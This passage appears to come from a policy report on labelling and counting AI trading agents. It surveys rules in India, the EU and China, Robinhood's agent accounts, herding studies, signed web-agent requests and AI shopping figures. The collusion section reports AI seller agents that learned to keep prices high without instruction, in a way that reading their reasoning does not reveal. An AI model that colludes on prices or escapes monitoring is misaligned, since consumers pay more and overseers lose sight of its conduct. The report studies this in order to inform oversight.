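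A competitor would learn much less from a total for agents' short positions in all housebuilders than from a figure for Vistry alone, but the total would still show whether agents were collectively betting against the industry.

These costs fall on operators with a strategy worth copying. The 2,000 strangers whose agents share only a model have no such strategy to protect, and each of their positions is far below the European thresholds. FINRA's method would suit them better. Brokers could add up the positions in all agent-traded accounts and report one figure per stock, without naming anyone.

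Publishing that figure could still hurt the account owners. Suppose it showed that agents held 8% of a small company, and traders knew that agents using a popular model tend to sell after a 5% fall. A predatory trader could push the price down by 5%, wait for the agents to sell, and buy the shares back cheaply. The fund in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model faces a similar risk, but here the forced sellers are many small investors who don't know they are acting together. Regulators could reduce the danger by receiving the figure daily and publishing it weeks later, but the delay wouldn't help if the agents held the shares for months.

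## Labels for trading algorithms in India, the European Union and China

Large-trader numbers, customer codes and short-selling notices identify a person or a firm, but not the software that chose a trade. India, the European Union and China also collect information about the software. India and the EU use algorithm labels, codes that identify the trading program behind an order. All three regimes cover automated trading in general, not only AI agents.

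### India: codes issued by the exchange

Many retail investors in India want to trade through software that sends orders to their broker over an API, an interface between programs. The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set rules for this in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). The broker must tag every algorithmic order with an identifier issued by the stock exchange. The broker also needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm and for any change to it.

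Exchanges vet the companies that sell trading algorithms to the public, and brokers may deal only with vendors that an exchange has approved. SEBI doesn't regulate these vendors. Each vendor is legally the broker's agent, so the broker is responsible for the vendor's software.

Investors who write their own programs need to register them only if they send more than 10 orders per second, a threshold set by the National Stock Exchange (NSE), according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. Brokers must reject orders above that rate from unregistered programs. Slower programs still carry a generic label, according to the broker Angel One. Few AI agents would need to register under this rule, since a program could send 225,000 orders in one trading day without exceeding 10 per second.

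SEBI also divides algorithms by whether users can see how they work. A "white box" algorithm has open logic, such as splitting a large purchase into 20 equal parts. Users of a "black box" algorithm can't see or reproduce its logic. The algorithm's vendor must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on it, and register it as new whenever its logic changes.

NSE's *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading"* (2025) sets out a 13-digit code that shows how an order entered the market. The last digit marks the order as algorithmic or not, and a separate field holds the algorithm's ID. Under NSE's *Pre-Trade risk controls* (2025), the exchange has rejected orders since August 2025 if the two do not match. This catches careless mistakes, but not a broker that wrongly marks an order as manual in both places.

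India's system, unlike the American ones, can link orders from the same vendor's algorithm across brokers, because the algorithm can keep the same ID at each one. If 2,000 unrelated people used one vendor's agent and each sold 500 shares, all their orders would reach the exchange with the same ID, and the exchange could add up the million shares while the selling was still going on. But if each person had built their own agent on the same AI model, their orders would carry the generic label and be mixed in with those of every other slow homemade program.

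### A slow rollout

The rules took full effect on April 1, 2026, eight months later than planned. SEBI (2025) said the last delay was because most brokers needed more time to adapt their systems after the exchanges revised the technical details. From January 5, brokers that had missed interim deadlines could not take on new retail customers for API trading. In February, more than half of the brokers in an industry survey were using or testing an algorithmic trading system, and one in five didn't want one, according to Informist's *More stockbrokers moving to algo trade, says Association of NSE Members* (2026).

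In November 2026, the NSE warned brokers and vendors not to extend the exemption for homemade programs to ordinary investors by classifying them as "tech-savvy" clients, a category for people who program their own algorithms. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that brokers must get a signed statement of eligibility from each such client. The penalty is ₹5,000 per missing statement, capped at ₹100,000 (a little over $1,000), so a broker pays nothing more for missing statements beyond the first 20.

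Misclassification could also distort the data, because a vendor's total will be too small if a client runs the vendor's program under the generic label. AI models that write code make the category harder to apply, because a customer can now describe a strategy in plain English and get a working program. That customer has arguably developed an algorithm, but without any programming knowledge.

### The European Union: codes chosen by the firm

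Investment firms in the EU send regulators a report on each transaction. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the person or algorithm responsible for executing it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from execution algorithms, which handle the resulting orders. If a fund's program chooses to buy 100,000 Siemens shares and a second program splits the purchase into 500 orders, the report identifies both programs. The same distinction would be useful for AI agents, because an agent that picks stocks raises different concerns from one that only looks for a good time to carry out a person's decision.

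The reporting regulation, available from Lexaris, calls for "unique, robust and consistent identifiers" so that regulators can detect market abuse. But each firm assigns its own codes. If two banks use the same vendor's algorithm, one might call it ALGO-17 and the other X9, and a regulator couldn't tell from the codes that they were the same. European regulators can therefore trace one firm's faulty program through all its trades, but unlike the NSE, they can't easily add up the trades a vendor's algorithm makes across firms.

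Reports are also harder to fill in when a firm uses another firm's algorithm. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, considered how the firm should complete the execution field in that case (ESMA, 2020). The same question would come up constantly with AI agents, because most deployers rent their models.

A bigger gap is in labelling customers' own agents. The UK kept the European fields after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *ANNEX II Content and format of order records* describes the decision code as identifying the person or algorithm "within the investment firm". If a customer's agent decides to sell and the broker only passes on the order, the code doesn't identify the agent.

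### China: descriptions of accounts

China attaches the information to accounts instead of individual orders. Anyone who trades stocks by program must first report the account, its capital and borrowing, the trading strategy, and the software and technical systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading*. They must report important changes within five trading days. Under the same rule, if a deployer of AI agents replaced their model on a Monday, the regulator's records could be wrong until the following Monday.

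The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued the underlying rules in May 2024. They took effect that October and also apply to foreign investors. One of the CSRC's reasons was that program trading may lead to "strategy convergence and trading resonance", as Conventus Law's *China CSRC issues the Administrative Rules for Program Trading* translates it. This is the concern about herding, and China's rules are unusual in partly addressing what many traders do together.

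Faster traders in China have to report more, including their maximum order rate and daily number of orders. The country's stock exchanges define high-frequency trading as more than 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or more than 20,000 in a day, from a single account, according to Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading* (2025). Over a four-hour trading day, 20,000 is about 1.4 per second, so a program that trades steadily can pass the daily threshold at a rate far below 300 per second.

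A firm could stay under both limits by splitting its orders among several accounts. The exchanges have some protection against this because they can classify other behavior as high-frequency trading, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CSRC's New Rules on Programme Trading in China*. They also watch for very large purchases or sales within one minute. That test would be more useful for AI agents, which can move a price with a few large orders.

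China has since extended reporting to futures, with a deadline of April 9, 2026 for some traders, according to Chambers' *CSRC released the Provisions on Futures Program Trading*. If a client still hasn't reported after a warning, the futures broker must refuse any order that opens a new position, according to Conventus Law. This is much stricter than the American rule on large stock traders, which lets a broker keep trading for an unregistered customer.

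| | India | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the information | Each order | Each transaction report | Each account |
| Who assigns the algorithm's code | Exchange | Investment firm | No code; the trader describes the software |
| Can regulators group one vendor's customers? | Yes, by algorithm ID | Not from the codes alone | Only if traders describe the software alike |
| Are customers' own programs included? | Yes, often under a generic label | Not in the decision field | Yes |

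### What regulators have learned

SEBI compared traders who used algorithms with those who didn't in *Analysis of Profits & Losses in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY22-FY24)*, a study of the futures and options market. *Number of Traders*, a post on the forum TradingQnA, gives the number of users in each group:

| Type of trader | Used algorithms | Share of the group's profits that went to algorithm users |
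|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | 306 of 376 (81%) | 97% |
| Firms trading their own money | 347 of 626 (55%) | 96% |
| Individuals | 13% of 9.57 million | Not given |

The study counted anyone who made at least one algorithmic trade in a year as an algorithm user, so its figures don't show that algorithms earned nearly all the profits. A fund that made 9,999 trades by hand and one by program would have all its profits in the last column. Larger and better-informed firms may also be more likely to use algorithms. A study of AI agents could avoid the first problem by adding up profits by order instead of by trader.

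The 13% figure for individuals is too high because brokers use algorithms to forcibly close customers' positions near the end of the day, which made those customers look like algorithm users. The NSE's current format has a separate digit for these orders and classifies them as non-algorithmic.

Algorithms accounted for about 54% of the value of trades in India's stock market by the end of February 2025, according to a Business Standard editorial. China Daily's *Quant trading rules to boost confidence* (2024) reports that a CSRC official put program trading at about 29% of the value traded in mainland Chinese shares in April 2024 and at over 50% in some mature markets. These figures are hard to compare because the countries define automated trading differently.

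The reported share also depends on the counting method, because every trade has two sides. If algorithms place 54% of buy orders and 54% of sell orders by value, and the orders match at random, then about 79% of trades involve at least one algorithm. Anyone who publishes a total for AI agents should specify whether it counts the orders agents place or the trades with an agent on at least one side.

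There is little evidence about how the rules affect trading. Caixin Global's *Stock exchanges pledge equal treatment for Chinese, foreign high-frequency traders* (2024) reports that by July 2024, before the new rules took effect, the number of high-frequency accounts in China had fallen by over 20% that year. The drop may reflect the wider crackdown on computer-driven funds, and the number of accounts doesn't measure how much trading or liquidity the market lost.

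The effect of reporting will also be hard to separate from the effect of fees. The CSRC planned fees based on the number of orders and cancellations, and Xinhua's *China to draw "red line" on algorithmic trading* (2024) says the aim was to raise costs and slow trading down. Spreads could widen because of the fees even if the reporting does no harm.

India's labels could help settle a current dispute over the closing auction, which sets the day's final prices. In October 2026, the NSE's chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed algorithms for turmoil in the auction and said traders should retrain them instead of asking SEBI to change the auction (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). A breakdown of the auction's orders by algorithm ID would be much better evidence than either side's opinion, because it could show whether a few widely used programs or many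 unrelated ones caused the trouble.

### When the strategy is a prompt

The NSE defines automated trading as software that generates orders "upon the fulfillment of certain specified parameters". That describes a program that sells whenever a stock falls 5%, but not really an agent whose owner has told it to "protect my savings if things look bad", because the model decides each time what counts as bad.

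Under SEBI's rules, such an agent would probably be classed as a black box, so its vendor would have to register it again whenever its logic changed. For a general-purpose model, it is unclear whether the logic is the model itself, the vendor's standing instructions, the customer's prompt, or some combination. If prompts count and 2,000 customers each change theirs once a week, the exchange would receive 104,000 registrations a year. If only the model counts, a single registration would cover every strategy a customer could ask for.

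Neither choice gives a label that reliably groups similar behavior. Take four agents:

| Agent | Product | Underlying model | Customer's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Product 1 | Model X | Buy after sharp falls |
| B | Product 1 | Model X | Sell after sharp falls |
| C | Product 2 | Model X | Sell after sharp falls |
| D | Product 2 | Model Y | Sell after sharp falls |

A product label groups A with B, although one buys when the other sells. It separates B from C, although B and C have the same model and instruction. A model label correctly groups B with C, but it includes A and leaves out D, which would sell at the same time as B and C.

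A label is therefore better for finding accounts that might act alike than for proving that they do. The regulator would still have to check their trades, and it should total purchases and sales separately because price changes depend mainly on the difference between them.

The label also determines what a regulator can switch off. SEBI requires exchanges to be able to halt all orders from one algorithm ID. This makes sense when a conventional program has a bug, since every copy has it. Halting every agent that runs on Model X would stop B and C from selling in a crash, but it would also stop A from buying, which could make the fall worse. In October 2026, SEBI was finalizing AI guidelines that include kill switches, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026).

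### Recording the model and its version

A useful record would need several fields:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product and deployer | Product 1, from Firm P | Finds faults in the deployer's software |
| Model and exact version | Model X, June release | Links different products that share a model |
| Modifications | Further trained on Firm P's data | Separates altered models from the original |
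| Role | Chose the trade, or only executed it | Shows how much the agent decided |
| Source of the strategy | Deployer's template, or customer's own words | Shows whether customers may share a strategy |
| Start date | September 1 | Keeps old orders linked to the right version |

Each order could carry only a short code that points to an entry in a central register, where the exchange keeps the details. The European Union already separates decisions from execution, India issues codes centrally, and China asks traders to describe their software. These systems lack a standard name for each model version, so two deployers using the same version might describe it differently.

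The code should be attached to each order rather than to the account. Some products switch between models depending on the difficulty of the task, so an account-level label could become wrong within a day.

Prompts are harder to record. A deployer could submit a hash, a short code computed from the text, without revealing the text. Two accounts with identical instructions would have identical hashes. But changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes would find customers who use the same template but miss those who ask for the same thing in their own words.

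### What firms would object to

Deployers would probably object on grounds of confidentiality. SEBI has already told exchanges to protect retail strategies with measures such as non-disclosure agreements and encrypted submissions. The objection is strong for prompts, which may contain the whole strategy, and for special training, but much weaker for the name of a widely available model, at least if only the regulator receives it. Deployers could keep their prompts on file and hand them over during an investigation.

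Firms would also object to waiting for approval. AI developers release new versions often, and a deployer might have to keep running a faulty version while an exchange reviewed its replacement. China's approach of reporting changes afterward avoids this delay. A deployer could also report a new version on the day it switches, which would keep the labels accurate without giving the exchange a veto.

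Some deployers couldn't comply with India's current rules. According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), vendors' strategies must run on the broker's servers. A deployer that rents a model over the internet usually can't install it there. It could run the rest of the agent's software on the broker's server and query the model remotely, but then the model that makes the decisions would be outside the broker's control, which the rule is meant to prevent.

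Deployers might not know which version of a model they are using, either. Some developers offer a model under a general name that always points to the latest release, so the version can change without the deployer doing anything. The developer would have to supply the version with each response, and might resist if it feared being blamed for trades it had no part in.

The more burdensome a label is, the more reason people have to avoid it. In India, orders that customers enter by hand on a broker's website always carry a non-algorithmic code. An AI agent that filled in the website's form and clicked "sell" would therefore count as human unless the broker detected it. Cryptographic identifiers for web agents could help brokers recognize such agents, but only those whose operators choose to use them.

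## AI agents trading for customers of US retail brokers

An AI agent that clicks through a broker's website can look like a human customer. Robinhood gives agents a separate way to connect and a separate account, so it can count their orders without relying on customers to label them. Its figures are probably the closest available to a public total of agent trading in US markets, although it isn't clear what some of them measure.

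### How the agents get access

Since late May 2026, Robinhood's customers have been able to connect their own agents to the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models operate external software. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives instructions for products such as Codex and Grok, and the same link works on any other AI platform that supports MCP.

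In late September, Robinhood added agents to its own app and offered them to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the customer named the agent and chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, its GPT-6 Sol or Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The customer could ask for a single trade, such as $200 of Ford stock, or set up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades if certain conditions are met.

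The agent's account starts empty, and the customer decides how much to put in. An agent can analyze the customer's other Robinhood accounts but trades with the money in its own account, according to The Information. Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time.

Roberts describes trade approvals as opt-in, while Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says they are on by default. Many people never change a default setting, so the default could determine whether a human sees most of the trades in advance.

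Interactive Brokers is stricter. According to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*, an agent's draft trade goes to a separate tab, and the client decides whether to submit it as an order. A count of orders placed by agents would therefore be zero at Interactive Brokers, even if agents had proposed every order.

### What Robinhood's numbers count

Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, The Information reported. By late September they had opened over 150,000, all through the more technical MCP connection. Growth has been fast, but the number of agent accounts is still only about 0.5% of the number of Robinhood customers.

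Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That averages about 200 transactions a day for each of the 150,000 accounts, or about one every two minutes of the regular trading day.

The 30 million transactions a day probably include requests for prices, balances and news, which agents make constantly. They are very unlikely to all be trades. On its third-quarter earnings call in late October, Robinhood said that agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). If the transactions were all trades averaging $10, agents would have been trading $300 million a day, more than all the money they held a month later.

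Records from another company suggest how large the difference could be. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two fleets of agents that their firm ran for users:

| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| What it traded | Memecoins, with real money | Crypto futures, mostly with simulated money |
| Times the agents ran | 7.5 million model calls | 231,638 turns |
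| Resulting trades | About 300,000 | 14,596 |
| Trades per run | 4% | 6% |

If Robinhood's agents traded at these rates, 30 million transactions would mean 1.2 to 1.9 million trades a day, or 8 to 13 per account. The true number could be much lower, because an agent may send several software requests each time it runs. Crypto agents that run on a fixed schedule may also behave differently from agents that buy stocks for retail investors.

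Anyone who read the 30 million as a count of trades could therefore overestimate agent trading by a factor of 25 or more. A useful report would give separate figures for requests, orders and completed trades. It should also distinguish accounts from people, since Robinhood lets one person hold up to ten self-directed individual accounts and counts an agent account as one of them.

### Which models the agents use

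Between January and June 2026, at least ten retail brokers and trading-platform companies connected AI agents to live customer accounts. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that nine of the ten launches named Anthropic's Claude as a supported model. Five named ChatGPT, three Grok and two Gemini.

These counts don't show that Claude makes 90% of the trades, or even most of them. Some launches named several models, which is why the counts add up to 19, and MCP lets a broker accept whichever model the customer prefers. The counts also give a platform with a few hundred agents the same weight as Robinhood. Robinhood's agents may not follow the pattern, because the broker is offering the cheaper GPT-6 Luna free until the end of the year and charging for the others.

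Many accounts can place identical orders even when only one agent is deciding. Investors put about $27 million into copying a single portfolio that uses Claude, according to Finance Magnates' *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain*. The original portfolio started with $50,000 and had gained 19% by early August, so it was worth about $60,000. If it sold everything, the copies would sell roughly 450 times as much. A count of agents would show only one agent with a small account, not the copies.

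### Above the line together, far below it alone

The SEC's large-trader rule applies to anyone who trades $20 million of stock in a day. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts traded $500 a day, together they would trade $75 million, almost four times the threshold. But each account would reach 0.0025% of the threshold, so nobody would have to register.

An average of $500 is probably too high. With $250 million spread over at least 150,000 accounts, the average account holds no more than about $1,700, and it would have to trade 30% of its balance every day. The total depends heavily on this percentage:

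| Share of the $250 million traded each day | Average per account | Total | Compared with the $20 million level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $33 | $5 million | A quarter |
| 8% | $133 | $20 million | Equal |
| 30% | $500 | $75 million | Nearly four times |

Agents at Robinhood may or may not be trading as much as one large trader, but they will easily pass that level if the accounts keep growing as they did over the summer.

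Even $75 million is tiny compared with the whole US stock market, but it could still matter in one small company's stock. Suppose $10 million of a company's shares change hands on a normal day and the price typically moves by 4%. If one in ten of the agent accounts sold $500 of the stock, the sales would total $7.5 million. The square-root rule for large orders would predict a fall of about 3.5%. A total for the whole market would hide this, so a report on agents would need figures for each stock.

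Trades by agents in Robinhood's app would count together if the SEC decided that Robinhood, not the customer, has discretion over them. According to Roberts, Robinhood's view is that hosting an agent isn't financial advice and that using one is like asking the internet or a friend. However, the agents also place orders, which a friend doesn't usually do.

### Copying and thinking alike

Agents can make the same trade because they copy each other or because they separately reach the same conclusion. The evidence for copying is fairly weak, but there is better evidence for the second explanation.

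The Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people tested copying. Hansen and Lee put language models into a classic experiment first run with finance professionals. Each participant had a private clue about an asset's value and chose whether to trust it or follow the crowd. The models followed their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). The models ignored their own information and joined a cascade in 0–9% of decisions, compared with roughly 20% for people.

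That is reassuring only if the agents' private clues differ, and in a real market many agents read the same news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also describes tests in which models copied analyst ratings the researchers had shown them, so ignoring other traders doesn't make an agent independent.

Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, separated the two explanations more directly. They gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money and let them trade at live prices for seven days in October 2026. The agents came from four model families, each divided into five groups of ten. One group in each family worked in isolation, while agents in the other four groups could read each other's messages or notes.

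All 50 agents running on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought the semiconductor stock TSM, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the ten agents that had no contact with any other agent bought at the same price in the same second, so blocking communication between agents would not have prevented this.

Communication seemed to make agents running some of the other models choose more similar portfolios. Pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents had an average of 14% of their portfolios in common, not counting a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In DeepSeek's communicating groups, the overlap was 30–40%. For Grok, it rose from 8% in isolation to 20–44% in the groups with message boards. But there was only one group for each combination of model and setup, so an early chance event could have shaped a whole group.

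The researchers conclude that herding studies should compare agents with others that have had no contact. The same comparison would help a regulator. If 90% of Opus agents buy a stock and isolated ones would have bought it at the same rate, the pattern gives no reason to suspect coordination, although it would affect the price as much as coordinated buying.

All 200 agents had essentially the same instructions, which probably made them more alike than real customers' agents would be. Barton and colleagues' first fleet is a better guide to how similar customers' agents would be. Its 3,505 accounts used one model, but their owners chose settings for risk, trade size and other preferences, and could write their own strategies. Even so, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour on March 1.

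Some of the study's other evidence of herding is weaker. It counts 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The fleet averaged about 100 trades every ten minutes, so ten accounts could often have sold in the same period by coincidence. The accounts' holdings also became more similar over the three weeks, but the organizers were regularly eliminating the weakest token, which left fewer tokens to choose from.

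### What makes agents differ

In Barton and colleagues' second fleet, the user's risk setting strongly predicted how much an agent borrowed to trade, and lasting differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in borrowing. Customers with different tastes for risk would therefore trade different amounts even if their agents chose the same investments.

The agents' purchases depended partly on what the platform showed them. It listed the three assets that had risen most, and the agents bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed but was otherwise similar. A broker that shows every agent the same list could push customers into the same stock whichever models they use. To explain a burst of buying, a regulator might need to know what information the broker supplied as well as which model made the decision.

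Using several models gives less protection than one might expect. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three small model families. They announced the same layoffs in a short factual version and in a version with added explanation. Mistral's agents, a third of the total, placed 17.5% of the orders in the announcement round with the factual version and 57.4% with the explanation. Over the 30 pairs of markets, adding the explanation moved the agents' combined orders from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

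Mixing models made one-sided trading less common in another test, in which a company announced a new share issue. Agents in Mistral-only markets then placed only buy orders, and agents in Qwen-only markets placed only sell orders. When the researchers mixed three model families, orders were all on one side in four of 30 markets. A regulator would therefore learn more from each model's share of orders than from its share of accounts.

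The advantage of mixing models may shrink as they improve, since more capable models tend to act more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested this by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and comparing their responses after removing the part that corrected a wrong price. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike their responses were. Seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, so these results are less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

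The study also estimates how much of the models' individual variation would cancel out in a large group. If *N* models each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first term disappears as the group grows. For these models, the second term was about half of a single model's variance, so adding more models could remove at most about half of that variance. When all the traders in the study's simulated market were AI agents reading the same misleading commentary, average pricing errors reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders.

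The biggest gap in this evidence is how agents behave under market stress. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that no experiment has tested whether agents herd more in a crisis. In a simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The simulation shows how much damage such agents could do, but it doesn't measure how many of Robinhood's customers have one.

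### Collusion without an agreement

Agents that set prices can also learn to keep them high without anyone telling them to. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two AI sellers instructed to care about long-term profit settled on a price of $1.80. Instructing one of them to care only about immediate profit weakened the collusion considerably, and the average price over ten runs fell to $1.62.

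Collusion is less of a concern for Robinhood's customers than herding is. It requires enough control over a price to keep it high, and an account with $1,700 has almost no control over the price of a large company's stock. Collusion could be a greater problem if a few AI agents were the main dealers in a small market.

Collusion between agents would also be harder to find. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that investigators can't detect it just by reading the agents' reasoning. An authority that collected each agent's explanations could therefore miss it, and would need to compare the prices that competing agents set over time.

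### Congress, the SEC and FINRA

A month after Robinhood's first launch, House Democrats sent SEC Chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions in a letter dated June 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risk that agents with similar training data or goals could cause herding, volatility or manipulation. They also asked who is liable for an agent's trades, whether AI developers might have to register, and whether the SEC had required safeguards such as transaction logs.

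The letter's deadline for written answers was July 31, and the SEC doesn't appear to have published any. None of the questions was about how much agents trade. Without knowing that, the SEC couldn't answer the question about herding with anything better than simulations.

In a speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC Chairman Atkins took the general position that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and said the SEC won't dictate which models they use. He also acknowledged that errors could spread at an alarming speed if many firms adopted the same tools.

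The principle that each firm answers for its own tools fits Robinhood's September product better than its May one. Robinhood chose the models in the September product and runs the service, so it looks like the deployer. It is much less clear who the deployer is in the May product, where customers connect their own agents. The principle also does little about herding across brokers.

FINRA has described the trend without making new rules. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents that execute trades among six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, and recording which model version they used and when. Those records would be very useful for a report on agents, but FINRA only suggests keeping them, and its suggestions mainly concern the tools that firms use themselves, not the agents that customers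 bring.

The finance industry has asked for narrower reporting. At a Treasury Department roundtable in March 2026, participants proposed confidential reporting of AI incidents without punishment, according to U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). These reports would help regulators learn from malfunctions but would not cover a sell-off in which every agent worked as its owner intended.

### Who could report today

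The broker, the customer and the model developer each have part of the information:

| | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Every order and trade in its agent accounts | Agents at other brokers, or agents that log in as people |
| Customer | The instructions, and their own trades at every broker | What anyone else's agent is doing |
| Model developer | Requests to its model from users of many brokers | Whether an order went through, or what other developers' models are doing |

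Brokers are in the best position to report the aggregate activity of trading agents. They already report orders to regulators, and Robinhood can easily add up what agents buy and sell because agents trade in separate accounts. Robinhood also knows which model a customer picked in its app, although it may not know which model an outside agent uses.

Brokers may resist because they don't want responsibility for what the agents do. According to the House letter, the disclosures for these services say that brokers may not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Yet Robinhood (2026) said at its May launch that its support staff can review exactly what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. Counting orders would be much less intrusive and wouldn't require Robinhood to judge whether any of them were wise.

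The SEC could also count agents' orders itself if the Consolidated Audit Trail had a field for them. A broker with separate agent accounts would know which orders to mark. But brokers would need a common rule for orders that an agent drafts and a person approves, or Robinhood might mark them while Interactive Brokers did not.

Asking customers to report would achieve very little. Some 150,000 people would have to file reports on accounts that hold less than $2,000 on average, and many would probably forget or not know they had to.

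AI developers could detect trading patterns that individual brokers can't. If customers of nine brokers all used Claude, Anthropic might notice thousands of them trying to sell the same stock before any single broker saw anything unusual. But Anthropic would have to examine its users' requests, some of which would be research that never led to an order. A developer would intrude less on users if it only supplied the model version for order labels and left the counting to brokers and the SEC.

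## AI agents on websites and online platforms

Robinhood can count its customers' agents because it gives them separate accounts. Most websites have no separate access channel for agents, so they have to identify agents within their ordinary traffic. They can look for patterns in the traffic, read the name a program declares, or check a cryptographic signature.

Pattern detection relies on clues such as how quickly a visitor moves between pages and which network the visit comes from. It can find agents that don't identify themselves, but the result is an estimate, and agents that work through an ordinary browser are harder to spot.

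A simpler way to identify agents is by the names they declare. A browser or other program that requests a page normally sends a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software. An agent can identify itself there, but any other program can copy the name. The names also need sorting by purpose before they are counted. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, ranks the ten busiest AI bots at its US commerce customers. Its list includes ChatGPT-Agent, which acts for a user, alongside GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect web pages for training models.

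### One signed request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that would make declared names much harder to fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force is still working on it, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. A service signs its requests with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

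Suppose a service called CartPilot runs shopping agents on its own servers, and a user asks one of them to find a kettle at an online shop:

1. CartPilot publishes its public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent prepares a request for the shop's kettle page. It adds CartPilot's web address, a short code that identifies the key, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. CartPilot's software uses the private key to compute a signature that covers the shop's name and these added details, and attaches it to the request.
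4. The shop reads CartPilot's address from the request and downloads the public key from there. It can save the key for later requests.
5. The shop checks the signature with the key. If anyone has changed the shop's name, CartPilot's address or the expiry time, the check fails.

A successful check proves that someone holding CartPilot's private key signed the request. The shop can then group its records by service and find, for example, that CartPilot's agents made 40,000 requests that day.

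The shop still doesn't know who the users are. The 40,000 requests could come from one person with thousands of agents or from 40,000 people with one agent each. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, because websites could use the keys to track them. The signature also doesn't show which AI model made the decisions or whether CartPilot is trustworthy. A service with a bad reputation can set up a new address and start again.

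Copied signatures could also distort the count. A signature that covers only the shop's name works for any page on the shop's site until it expires, so someone who intercepts one can reuse it. The signature in the draft's sample request is valid for about three hours. A service can reduce this risk by also signing the page address.

The draft lets services sign extra information, so CartPilot could add a code for the user or the name of the model. The signature would prove that CartPilot supplied the information, but not that it was true. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that services also publish a card with their identity, purpose and expected request rate. A website could compare the expected rate with the rate of requests it receives.

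This depends on agents signing their requests, and few seem to identify themselves in a way that a site can verify. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions that the security company Arkose Labs observed between July and September had no verified identity disclosure, so a site that counted only verified agents would have missed nearly all of them. Meunier and Major warn against drawing any conclusion from a missing signature, since most web requests don't have one.

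### What the shopping figures count

Figures on AI shopping during the 2026 holiday season differ greatly because they measure different things. According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), "AI traffic" to US retail sites rose 91% from the previous Cyber Monday. Adobe counts consumers' clicks on links, such as those in a chatbot's answer, so the figure covers people who arrived from an AI service, not agents.

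Sales figures for AI shopping vary widely. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) gives a forecast of $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for Cyber Week. Adobe put all US online spending from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday at $48.6 billion, so the forecast presumably covers other countries too. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. The forecast is nearly 4,000 times that amount.

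Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over the same days in 2025. If its total was similar this year, agents accounted for about 0.05% of the money. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share of Black Friday orders at about one in 6,150, or 0.016%, although more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose.

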